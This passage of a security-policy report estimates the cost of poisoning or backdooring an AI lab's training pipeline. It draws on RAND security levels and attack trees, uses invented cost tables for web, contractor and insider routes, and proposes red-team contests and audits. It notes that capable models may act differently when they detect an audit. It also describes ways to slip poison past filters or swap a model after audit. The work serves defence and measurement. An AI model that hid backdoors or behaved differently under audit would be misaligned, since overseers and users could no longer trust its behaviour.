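To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of attacking a lab, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. The score reflects the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defences, accounting for whether the attacker would be willing to try. A defence against an attack belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. If only OC4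 and OC5 attackers can manage it, for example, the defence first appears in SL4. RAND adjusted the results through further rounds of consultation, so the levels don't follow mechanically from the scores.

RAND also explained why it distrusted cost estimates for state attackers. A flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it many times. The cost averages $25,000 per operation over 20 operations, and one more operation adds almost nothing. This is the reuse problem that Schechter and Smith described, except that here the attacker spreads the cost over different targets and over years.

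### From theft to tampering

RAND's report covers the theft of weights. It doesn't cover the integrity of models (their freedom from unauthorised changes) or rate data poisoning.

The attacker categories carry over fairly well from stealing weights to tampering with training, because they are based mainly on an attacker's resources rather than goals. Many of the ways into a lab are also the same. An intruder who has stolen an engineer's password may be able to edit training data as well as copy weights, and someone who takes bribes to leak files might also take them to change files. Strict control over who can access the training systems helps prevent both theft and tampering.

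Other parts apply poorly to tampering. RAND notes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice or block. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues come to less than two megabytes, and a single terabyte is more than half a million times larger. Limiting how much data can leave the building does not stop an attacker who needs to get two megabytes in. A thief needs permission to read the weights, while a saboteur needs permission to write to something that affects them, and different people may hold these permissions. The defender does have more time to detect tampering, because a theft is complete once the weights have left, but a change to the training data has to go unnoticed until the model's release and afterwards.

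Protecting weights can still make tampering more expensive. In *Pick Your Poison*, finding the most effective poisoned examples required fine-tuning a model similar to the target, but an attacker who had stolen the weights could search on the target itself.

Researchers have since extended the levels, but mostly to other secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply them to the techniques labs use to build models. They suggest that a lab might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its techniques. A lab could set a separate target for integrity in the same way. Their work also bears directly on tampering, because their experts rated attacks through the software supply chain, including the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components, as highly feasible for every category of attacker.

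Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, address tampering itself. They write that no framework like RAND's defines security levels for integrity, and they begin to fill this gap by profiling four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist organisations. Each profile covers motive, skill, resources, access and the consequences of getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne don't give budgets or staff numbers, or match the profiles to levels of defence.

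They consider states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They rank criminals lower because ransomware and theft pay better, which applies the break-even condition to a criminal's alternatives. They single out executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. RAND's categories don't fit executives well. A chief executive counts as an OC3 insider, but a system built to withstand OC3 may rely on approvals the chief executive can grant.

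Access matters more than money in their account of the attacks. They too treat pre-training data as open to outsiders and later data as mostly out of reach, but they add that attackers could abuse the ratings users give to a chatbot's answers. They suspect that labs check this later data less carefully. They are less worried about direct changes to the weights, since deleting weights or adding random noise leaves obvious traces. This reasoning doesn't cover the technique Microsoft demonstrated, which changes fewer than ten neurons and leaves a capable agent. They propose recording a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for the weights at each stage, which would expose such an edit unless the attacker could also alter the record.

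Combining RAND's categories with the evidence on training attacks gives a rough idea of what integrity ratings might look like.

| Way of tampering | Least capable attacker likely to manage it | Main evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posting poisoned text or code on the web | OC1 | one person reportedly did it to DeepSeek R1 |
| Publishing a backdoored model | OC1 | Paxton-Fear made one for under $100 |
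| Falsifying fine-tuning data or preference labels | OC3 (insider) | requires a contractor's or employee's access |
| Editing the reward model or training code | OC3 (insider or intruder) | requires permission to change internal systems |

The DeepSeek case comes from Banerjee and Aarne. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for training. Users could then exploit that text to get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. A subtler goal, such as making a coding agent insert security flaws only for certain customers, might well require a far more capable attacker, so each row should specify the attacker's goal.

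If the first row is roughly right, a lab could reach SL4 against theft and still be vulnerable to tampering by an amateur, because guarded buildings and isolated computers don't protect a model from text the lab collects from the web.

A draft standard for SL5 does include integrity. Its *Threat Model* adopts RAND's OC5 attacker, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion, and calls for protecting a model's inputs because an attacker could use them "to poison or backdoor" the model. It treats misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but the current revision has no measures specific to them. The standard covers only the top level, so it doesn't help a lab judge whether it could withstand a criminal group or a dishonest contractor.

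### The attackers that labs and the EU name

Labs' safety frameworks also describe attackers, usually by type. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing weights. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, and it gave no budget for any of these attackers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, recommended security in line with particular RAND levels, and so adopted RAND's budgets indirectly. In both documents, the security levels were meant to keep weights from leaving the company.

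The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves the choice of attacker largely to the developer. Companies that sign it must set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code sets no budget for these attackers either. Most of its security measures protect unreleased weights, but those against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. This goes further than the two companies' security levels, though a developer could comply without stating how capable a saboteur the check should catch.

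Labs revise these frameworks often, so the wording may have changed. In any case, a list of attacker types is hard to test. "Criminal groups" could mean two people with $5,000 or ten professionals with $1 million, and a lab that withstood only the first could still claim to have met its goal. RAND's definitions leave less room for this because an auditor can hire ten professionals for a few months and see how far they get.

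### How much rests on judgement

Ratings account for access and skill better than dollar estimates do. A contractor's password has no market price, but an evaluator can easily record that an attack requires one. Ratings are also less sensitive to bad data. By the earlier estimate, getting 250 documents into a training corpus might cost $190 or $19,000, depending on an unknown price per attempt. In RAND's categories, $190 is an OC1 attacker's budget and $19,000 is an OC3 attacker's. A hundredfold error therefore moves the rating by two categories, and a threefold error often wouldn't move it at all.

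The same coarseness means that ratings can miss real improvements. Attacks costing $20,000 and $900,000 both fall within the OC3 budget, so a lab could make tampering 45 times more expensive and keep the same rating. Ratings are therefore of little use for deciding whether a particular filter is worth its cost. An exchange rate would be much better for that.

RAND's experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and about less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about bribery and other human methods, supply chains, and what states can do, and they agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. These areas matter most for tampering with training. RAND describes its scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, since many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. Experts rating attacks on training would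 probably disagree even more, because they would have few real cases to draw on.

A rating for a single operation can also make a lab look safer than it is. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten of these operations target a lab that has a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

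The categories will need revising as AI improves. RAND scored what was feasible in 2024, when an attacker with a few thousand dollars was usually one person with ordinary skills. The three researchers who broke into OpenAI's systems in 2026 stayed within the OC2 budget, not counting the value of their own skilled time. An attacker with $10,000 can now buy a good deal of expertise that RAND's definition assumes only a larger team would have, so a lab that still meets every SL2 requirement may no longer withstand OC2 attackers.

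## What labs and auditors could measure and report

The prices and ratings described so far mostly cover one way of attacking a lab. To produce a figure for the whole alignment pipeline, labs and auditors have to add up the cost of the steps in each attack and compare the totals for all the routes an attacker might take.

### Adding steps and comparing routes

Security engineers estimate the cost of an attack with attack trees, which Schneier described in *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches below it are ways to reach it. The costs of required steps are added together, but when the attacker can choose between alternatives, only the cheapest one counts. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) formalizes this rule, defining the cheapest attack as the one whose basic steps have the smallest total cost.

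In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. A higher salary might raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could hire thugs to threaten the person instead. Schneier made the same point about PGP, an email encryption program. Its users worried about key length, but longer keys hardly matter if an attacker can record what the user types.

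When attempts often fail, adding up the cost of an attack's steps understates what a success costs. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues analysed a company whose competitor might steal its source code, using altered figures from a real case. A network attack cost $11,000 and had a 0.27% chance of working, while a robbery cost $101,000 and had a 45% chance. Dividing cost by chance gives about $4.1 million per success for the network attack and $224,000 for the robbery, so the robbery is far cheaper even though each attempt costs about nine times as much.

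By the break-even condition described earlier, an attack also has to cover the expected punishment, so it pays only if the prize *G* is larger than

*K* = (*C* + *qF*) / *p*

*K* is therefore the smallest prize that makes a route worth attempting. It is also the attacker's average total cost per success, if attempts are independent and the attacker can try again after getting caught. Being able to try again is a reasonable assumption for a state that hires other people to carry out its attacks, but a poor one for someone who would go to prison. The cost of attacking the pipeline is the lowest *K* among all the routes.

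### An example with three routes

Suppose an attacker wants a lab's next model to obey a hidden trigger. All the numbers below are invented.

| Route | Cost of the steps | Chance of success | Expected penalty | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | $8,000 to design the poison, $4,000 to place it | 5% | 1% chance of losing $100,000 | $260,000 |
| Labelling contractor | $18,000 bribe, $2,000 to choose the examples | 40% | 20% chance of losing $100,000 | $100,000 |
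| Insider | $240,000 bribe, $10,000 to prepare the change | 50% | 25% chance of losing $400,000 | $700,000 |

A single attempt costs the least through web data, at $12,000, but bribing a contractor costs the least per successful attack, at $100,000, so that is the reported cost of attacking the pipeline. The estimates count only the penalties the briber faces, because the bribe already pays the contractor or insider for their own risk. A state that doesn't fear foreign courts could ignore those penalties, which would halve the cost of the contractor route to $50,000.

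The next table shows how different defences would change these costs.

| Defence | Web data | Contractor | Insider | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $260,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| A web filter that cuts the chance of success to 0.5% | $2,600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| Monitoring that doubles the chance of catching an insider's briber | $260,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
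| Contractor checks that halve the chance of success and double the chance of punishment | $260,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $260,000 |
| An audit of the finished model that catches 60% of backdoors | $650,000 | $250,000 | $1,750,000 | $250,000 |

The web filter makes the web data route ten times as expensive but doesn't raise the pipeline's cost, because the contractor route is still the cheapest. The contractor checks triple the cost of the contractor route, but the pipeline's cost rises only to $260,000, because web data is then the cheapest route. The audit raises the pipeline's cost by the full factor of 2.5 because all three routes lead to the same finished model.

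Buldas and colleagues used their tree to choose between two defences in the same way. A $2 million package halved the robbers' chance of success and turned the competitor's expected profit of $319,000 into a loss of $896,000. A $1 million package doubled the chance of catching the robbers but still left the competitor an expected profit of $219,000, so the more expensive package was the better purchase. All the inputs were expert estimates. Buldas and colleagues argued that rough estimates are often enough to find the attacker's best route, which is true when the routes differ as much as they did in this example.

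### What could change the ranking

The example assumes that the attacker pays for a new design at every attempt, which widens the contractor attack's cost advantage over web data. If the attacker can reuse the $8,000 design, web data costs $8,000 once and then $5,000 per attempt, including the expected penalty. The total is $108,000 per success, compared with $97,000 for a contractor attack that reuses its examples. But reuse helps only if attempts fail by chance, because a design that the lab's filter detects will fail again.

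The web attacker would also need 20 attempts on average. If the lab trains two major models a year and the attacker makes one attempt on each, that takes ten years. Labs and auditors should therefore report how long an attack takes along with its cost.

An attacker can also combine routes. Suppose the attacker can buy details of the lab's filters for $5,000, and these raise the chance of success through web data from 5% to 20%. The cost per success falls to $90,000, lower than for any route in the table. Buldas and colleagues assume that steps are independent, but warn that this may be false. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which spies break into a lab to learn how it filters data, then flood public code repositories with text that will get through the filters. An analyst who priced the break-in and the web poisoning separately would miss this attack.

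A lab can set a lower bound on the cost of attacking its pipeline only if it has a lower bound for every route. If it can show that bribing an insider costs at least $500,000 but doesn't know what an attack through web data would cost, it has no lower bound for the pipeline.

### Planting marked data

A lab can measure how much poisoned text would survive its filters by planting harmless text that it can recognise later. It might place 10,000 marked documents on websites that have agreed to take part, then count how many reach the final training set. If 550 do, the survival rate is 5.5%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Banerjee and Aarne propose a related test in which the lab plants samples that its filters ought to catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

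A lab needs many test documents to show that a filter rarely misses. To be 95% confident that it catches 99.9% of a certain kind of text, the lab has to plant about 3,000 examples and see the filter catch them all. Even a filter that good may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could get a simple backdoor past it with 287 million tokens of poison, only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

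The planted text should resemble what an attacker would write. A filter for harmful content will pass harmless text, so a test that plants harmless text could overstate how much crude poison survives. Such a test is probably more accurate for poison disguised as ordinary writing. The people who run the filters shouldn't know the marks, or they could catch the planted text without catching anything else.

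The lab also should not count on removing the planted text afterwards, so the text has to be harmless even if the model learns it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a mechanism Anthropic used to exclude data had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into training.

An outside auditor could run a weaker version of the test without the lab's help by publishing invented facts on its own websites and asking the finished model about them. A correct answer would show that the text got into the training data, but a wrong answer would be only weak evidence that it didn't, because models don't retain everything they are trained on.

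### Testing the contractor route

A lab could test its quality checks on contractors' work by submitting deliberately wrong labels and counting how many the checks catch. With the vendor's permission, an auditor could also apply for a labelling job under a false identity to find out how hard it is to get hired.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that, before April 2026, even a relatively unsophisticated attacker could probably have got a job at one of the outside vendors that vetted workers for its human feedback platforms. Many of these vendors couldn't have screened out such an attacker. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access through the platforms to Anthropic's models with the biological-weapons filters off. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work.

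These disclosures suggest that an attacker might not need to bribe anyone. If getting hired cost $2,000, the cost of the contractor route in the example would fall from $100,000 to $60,000. But the disclosures concern the misuse of models, and don't show that a contractor could have planted a backdoor.

### Poisoning small copies of the pipeline

A lab can estimate the chance that an attack works by training small models with its own data mix, filters and later training stages, and poisoning some of them. If a 13-billion-parameter model costs roughly $100,000 to train, as estimated earlier, a 600-million-parameter model trained at the same ratio of text to parameters would cost about $200. A hundred of them would cost about $20,000, which a large lab and many auditors could afford.

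Three runs of an attack aren't enough to show how reliably it works. If all three succeed, the lab can be 95% confident only that the attack's chance of success is above 37%. Ten successes in ten runs would raise that lower bound to 74%.

Each poisoned model also needs a clean twin. If the poisoned copy recommends a certain company in 30% of answers and the twin does so in 25%, the poison probably accounts for only five percentage points. Without twins, testers can also credit a defence with gains that have another cause, as work by Xu and colleagues on image classifiers shows. In a standard benchmark, three of the 16 attacks used a training schedule that never reduced the learning rate (the size of each update) as it should have. This made the models less accurate to begin with, so some defences appeared to improve them. On clean twins trained with the faulty schedule from one of these attacks,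 three defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 percentage points, even though there was no poison to remove. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

An auditor can run these experiments without the lab's help by using open data and models, as most researchers do. The results would give a rough estimate of how much poisoned data an attack needs, but they wouldn't account for the effects of the lab's own filters or safety training.

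### Raising the attacker's access until the attack works

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) proposes a contest in which a red team tries to poison a model and a blue team tries to detect the attack. The red team wins if the model passes the blue team's checks and then misbehaves in use.

The blue team starts with the best available data filters and model audits, then freezes them. The red team attacks, and the organisers give it more access until it succeeds. It might get permission to insert large amounts of data at any point in training, then the chance to practise against the frozen defences, then the model's weights midway through training. Once an attack works, the organisers freeze it and the blue team tries to stop it. If the blue team can't, the organisers give it more powers too, such as access to complete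 records of the training data.

Forethought designed this contest to improve defences, but it could also help estimate the cost of an attack. Suppose the red team fails until it gets the weights midway through training, and then succeeds after 120 hours of skilled work and $5,000 of computing. At $200 an hour, the attack costs $29,000 plus the cost of stealing those weights. A RAND-style rating of the lab's protection against theft would give a rough idea of what the theft would cost.

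Banerjee and Aarne would run the contest in the reverse order, starting the team with full access and then reducing it. By Kaur's reasoning, this makes the team's later failures better evidence, because it has already shown its skill. But the team can't forget what it learned about the defences, so its later attacks may look easier than they would be for a real outsider. A new team of similar skill could take over for the rounds with less access.

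The proposal would also split the work between two teams. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the lab's systems, while specialist firms would assume they already had access and try to poison a model. The cost of the whole attack is the sum of the two teams' costs, provided the first team obtains the access that the second assumes. The specialists would attack a replica of the pipeline, because a successful attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure whether a replica is realistic enough, or how to test attacks on pre-training, which have to survive all the later stages.

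Forethought also describes three levels of protection for a lab. Under Plan A, the highest, the lab audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping a released model for another, and keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the records, and Plan C also leaves out the protection against swaps. The note's author suspects that leading companies are at Plan C. If so, an attacker could probably avoid poisoning the training data by swapping the model after the audit, and a cost estimate based only on data poisoning would be too high.

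### Records and model audits

Data records help an auditor judge whether someone could add data without the lab noticing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval of changes by more than one person, and a log of every filter applied. The lab would record the source and date of web text, and which model wrote any model-generated text. An auditor could then recompute the files' checksums and compare them with the log.

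Such records can't yet prove that a model came from the recorded data and nothing else. Training on the same data usually gives slightly different results each time, so an auditor can't simply repeat it and compare the weights. Saving every intermediate step would take an enormous amount of storage.

A lab could test its model audits directly by giving its auditors 20 models, ten with backdoors and ten without, and asking which are which. Finding six of the ten backdoored models would support the 60% in the example, though only for similar backdoors, and false alarms would count against the auditors. Anthropic expects backdoors from intentional poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Banerjee and Aarne think that tests of a model's answers alone are unlikely to find such backdoors,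 and that auditors need to examine the weights.

Checking the data instead may be no easier. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past a judge model even when researchers gave the judge an exact description of how the attack worked.

| Measurement | What it helps estimate | What the lab has to provide | What an auditor could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
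| Planted web data | share of poison that survives filtering | records of the data collected and kept | publish marked text and question the finished model |
| Contractor tests | cost of getting hired, chance of getting caught | permission, including from its vendors | very little |
| Small copies | amount of poison needed, chance of success | data mix, filters and training recipe | repeat the test on open data and models |
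| Red-team contest | access, time and computing needed | a replica pipeline with its defences | attack open models or public fine-tuning services |
| Data records | chance of adding data unnoticed | logs and checksums | very little |
| Model audit | share of backdoors caught before release | weights and planted backdoors | test answers, or examine weights if they are public |

### What a report should contain

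As of December 2026, no lab or outside auditor appears to publish a figure for what an attack on training would cost. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assesses the danger of poisoned training data for future models, but treats the model itself as the attacker. According to thezvi's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers the same eight dangers as before and rates the overall risk of misalignment as low. That rating doesn't show how much an outsider would have to spend to attack training.

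A lab could report the contractor route in the example like this, again with invented entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | the released model obeys a hidden trigger |
| Success threshold | at least half of triggered requests, with one try each |
| Attacker's knowledge | published research, but no details of the lab's filters |
| Date and system | December 2026, the pipeline for one named model |
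| Money | $18,000 for a bribe |
| Skilled time | 9 hours, valued at $200 an hour |
| Computing | $200 |
| Access | four weeks of writing fine-tuning examples |
| Risk to the attacker | a 20% chance of losing $100,000 |
| Cost per success | $15,000 to $330,000 |
| Evidence for the high end | the attack worked in 4 of 10 trials on small copies |
| Evidence for the low end | a team with $15,000 failed, after breaking a deliberately weakened copy on the same budget |
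| Routes not tested | web data, insiders, swapping the finished model |

The high end of the cost estimate comes from the small number of trials. An attack that works in four of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. At $40,000 per attempt, including the expected penalty, the cost per success is between about $54,000 and $330,000. The low end of the estimate comes from a failed search for cheaper attacks, because the $54,000 applies only to this attack and a better one might cost less.

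If a report lists the money, time, computing and access an attack requires separately, readers can apply their own prices to each. They can't do this with a single total, such as a Common Criteria score. For example, a reader worried about a contractor who acts out of conviction can leave the bribe out of the estimate, and one worried about a state can leave out the penalty for being caught.

Reporting the cost at a single success threshold can also mislead. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) calculates the lowest cost of doing different amounts of damage. A lab could similarly report what it would cost to make the trigger work on 10%, 50% and 90% of requests. If reaching 10% cost $5,000 and reaching 90% cost $500,000, an average would not show that difference.

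### Whether publication would help attackers

Attackers who see a low figure learn that a cheap attack exists, which may encourage them to look for it. Publishing the method would help them much more, since it would save them most of the cost of finding it. A lab could therefore publish the attack's goal, the date and the cost range, but leave out the method. It could also use broad bands such as "over $100,000", so that a small change in the figure wouldn't reveal which weakness it had just repaired.

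Someone outside the company still needs to read the omitted details. Anthropic gave the full text of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to METR, an independent evaluator, and asked it to comment on whether the omissions were appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and external review, so a cost figure would fit into the company's existing reports. But thezvi points out that the trust that can request an outside review of the August report hadn't done so.

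Banerjee and Aarne would go further and classify the results of red-team exercises, sharing only anonymised lessons between companies. That would be sensible for a working attack on a leading model. But if labs also kept the cost ranges secret, customers could not compare the labs, which was the problem Schechter set out to solve.

Labs can also leave too much out of their reports. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked an instance of its model Claude to review the August report. Claude objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident when it could have published a more abstract account.

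### How labs could game the figure

Labs may improve only what they expect auditors to measure. thezvi raises this concern about Anthropic's list of dangers, arguing that an argument against eight known dangers is reassuring about unknown ones only if the company hadn't prepared specifically for those eight. An auditor could avoid this problem by testing some attack routes without telling the lab which ones.

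Taking the lowest cost across routes helps a little, because a lab can't raise its figure by strengthening a route that is already expensive. But it also gives labs a reason to leave routes out, since an omission can never lower the figure and may raise it. In the example, a lab that failed to mention contractors would report $260,000 instead of $100,000. An auditor could discourage this by assigning each untested route the cost of the cheapest published attack of that kind until the lab provides better evidence.

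A lab could also change the definition of success. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its risk thresholds between its February and August reports, and thezvi expects labs to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Such changes can be reasonable, but to keep the figures comparable, the lab should fix the goal and threshold before testing and, if it later changes them, report the result under both the old and new definitions.

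### Small copies and weak testers

Small copies may not predict how a large model will behave. For simple backdoors the evidence is fairly encouraging, since Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents at every size they tested. But Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger models more quickly learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data. If that pattern continues, small copies will overstate the cost of attacking a large model, which is more dangerous than understating it. A lab could check by testing several sizes and then poisoning an isolated copy of its real model, taken late in training.

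More sophisticated goals are harder to test this way. Forethought is most concerned about models that secretly work for someone all the time, without a trigger. It expects such attacks to become catastrophic only when AI is much more capable than it was in January 2026. A small model may be unable to pursue a hidden aim, so its failure wouldn't show that the attack was expensive.

A capable model might also behave differently during the test. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare this to malware that does nothing when it detects that it is running on an analyst's test machine. They conclude that behaviour in an isolated test is only a rough guide to behaviour in the real world. An audit that caught 60% of planted backdoors might therefore catch fewer in a model that could tell when it was being audited.

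An attack can also fail because the testers weren't good enough. If they break a weakened copy first, as in the sample report, its weakness should be about as hard to find as the ones the lab worries about, because a team that finds an obvious flaw may still miss a subtle one. A failure on a budget of $15,000 is also weak evidence about what an attacker with $1 million could do, so the lab should publish the budget next to the result. A standing reward would bring in more testers, but only for parts of the pipeline that outsiders can safely attack.
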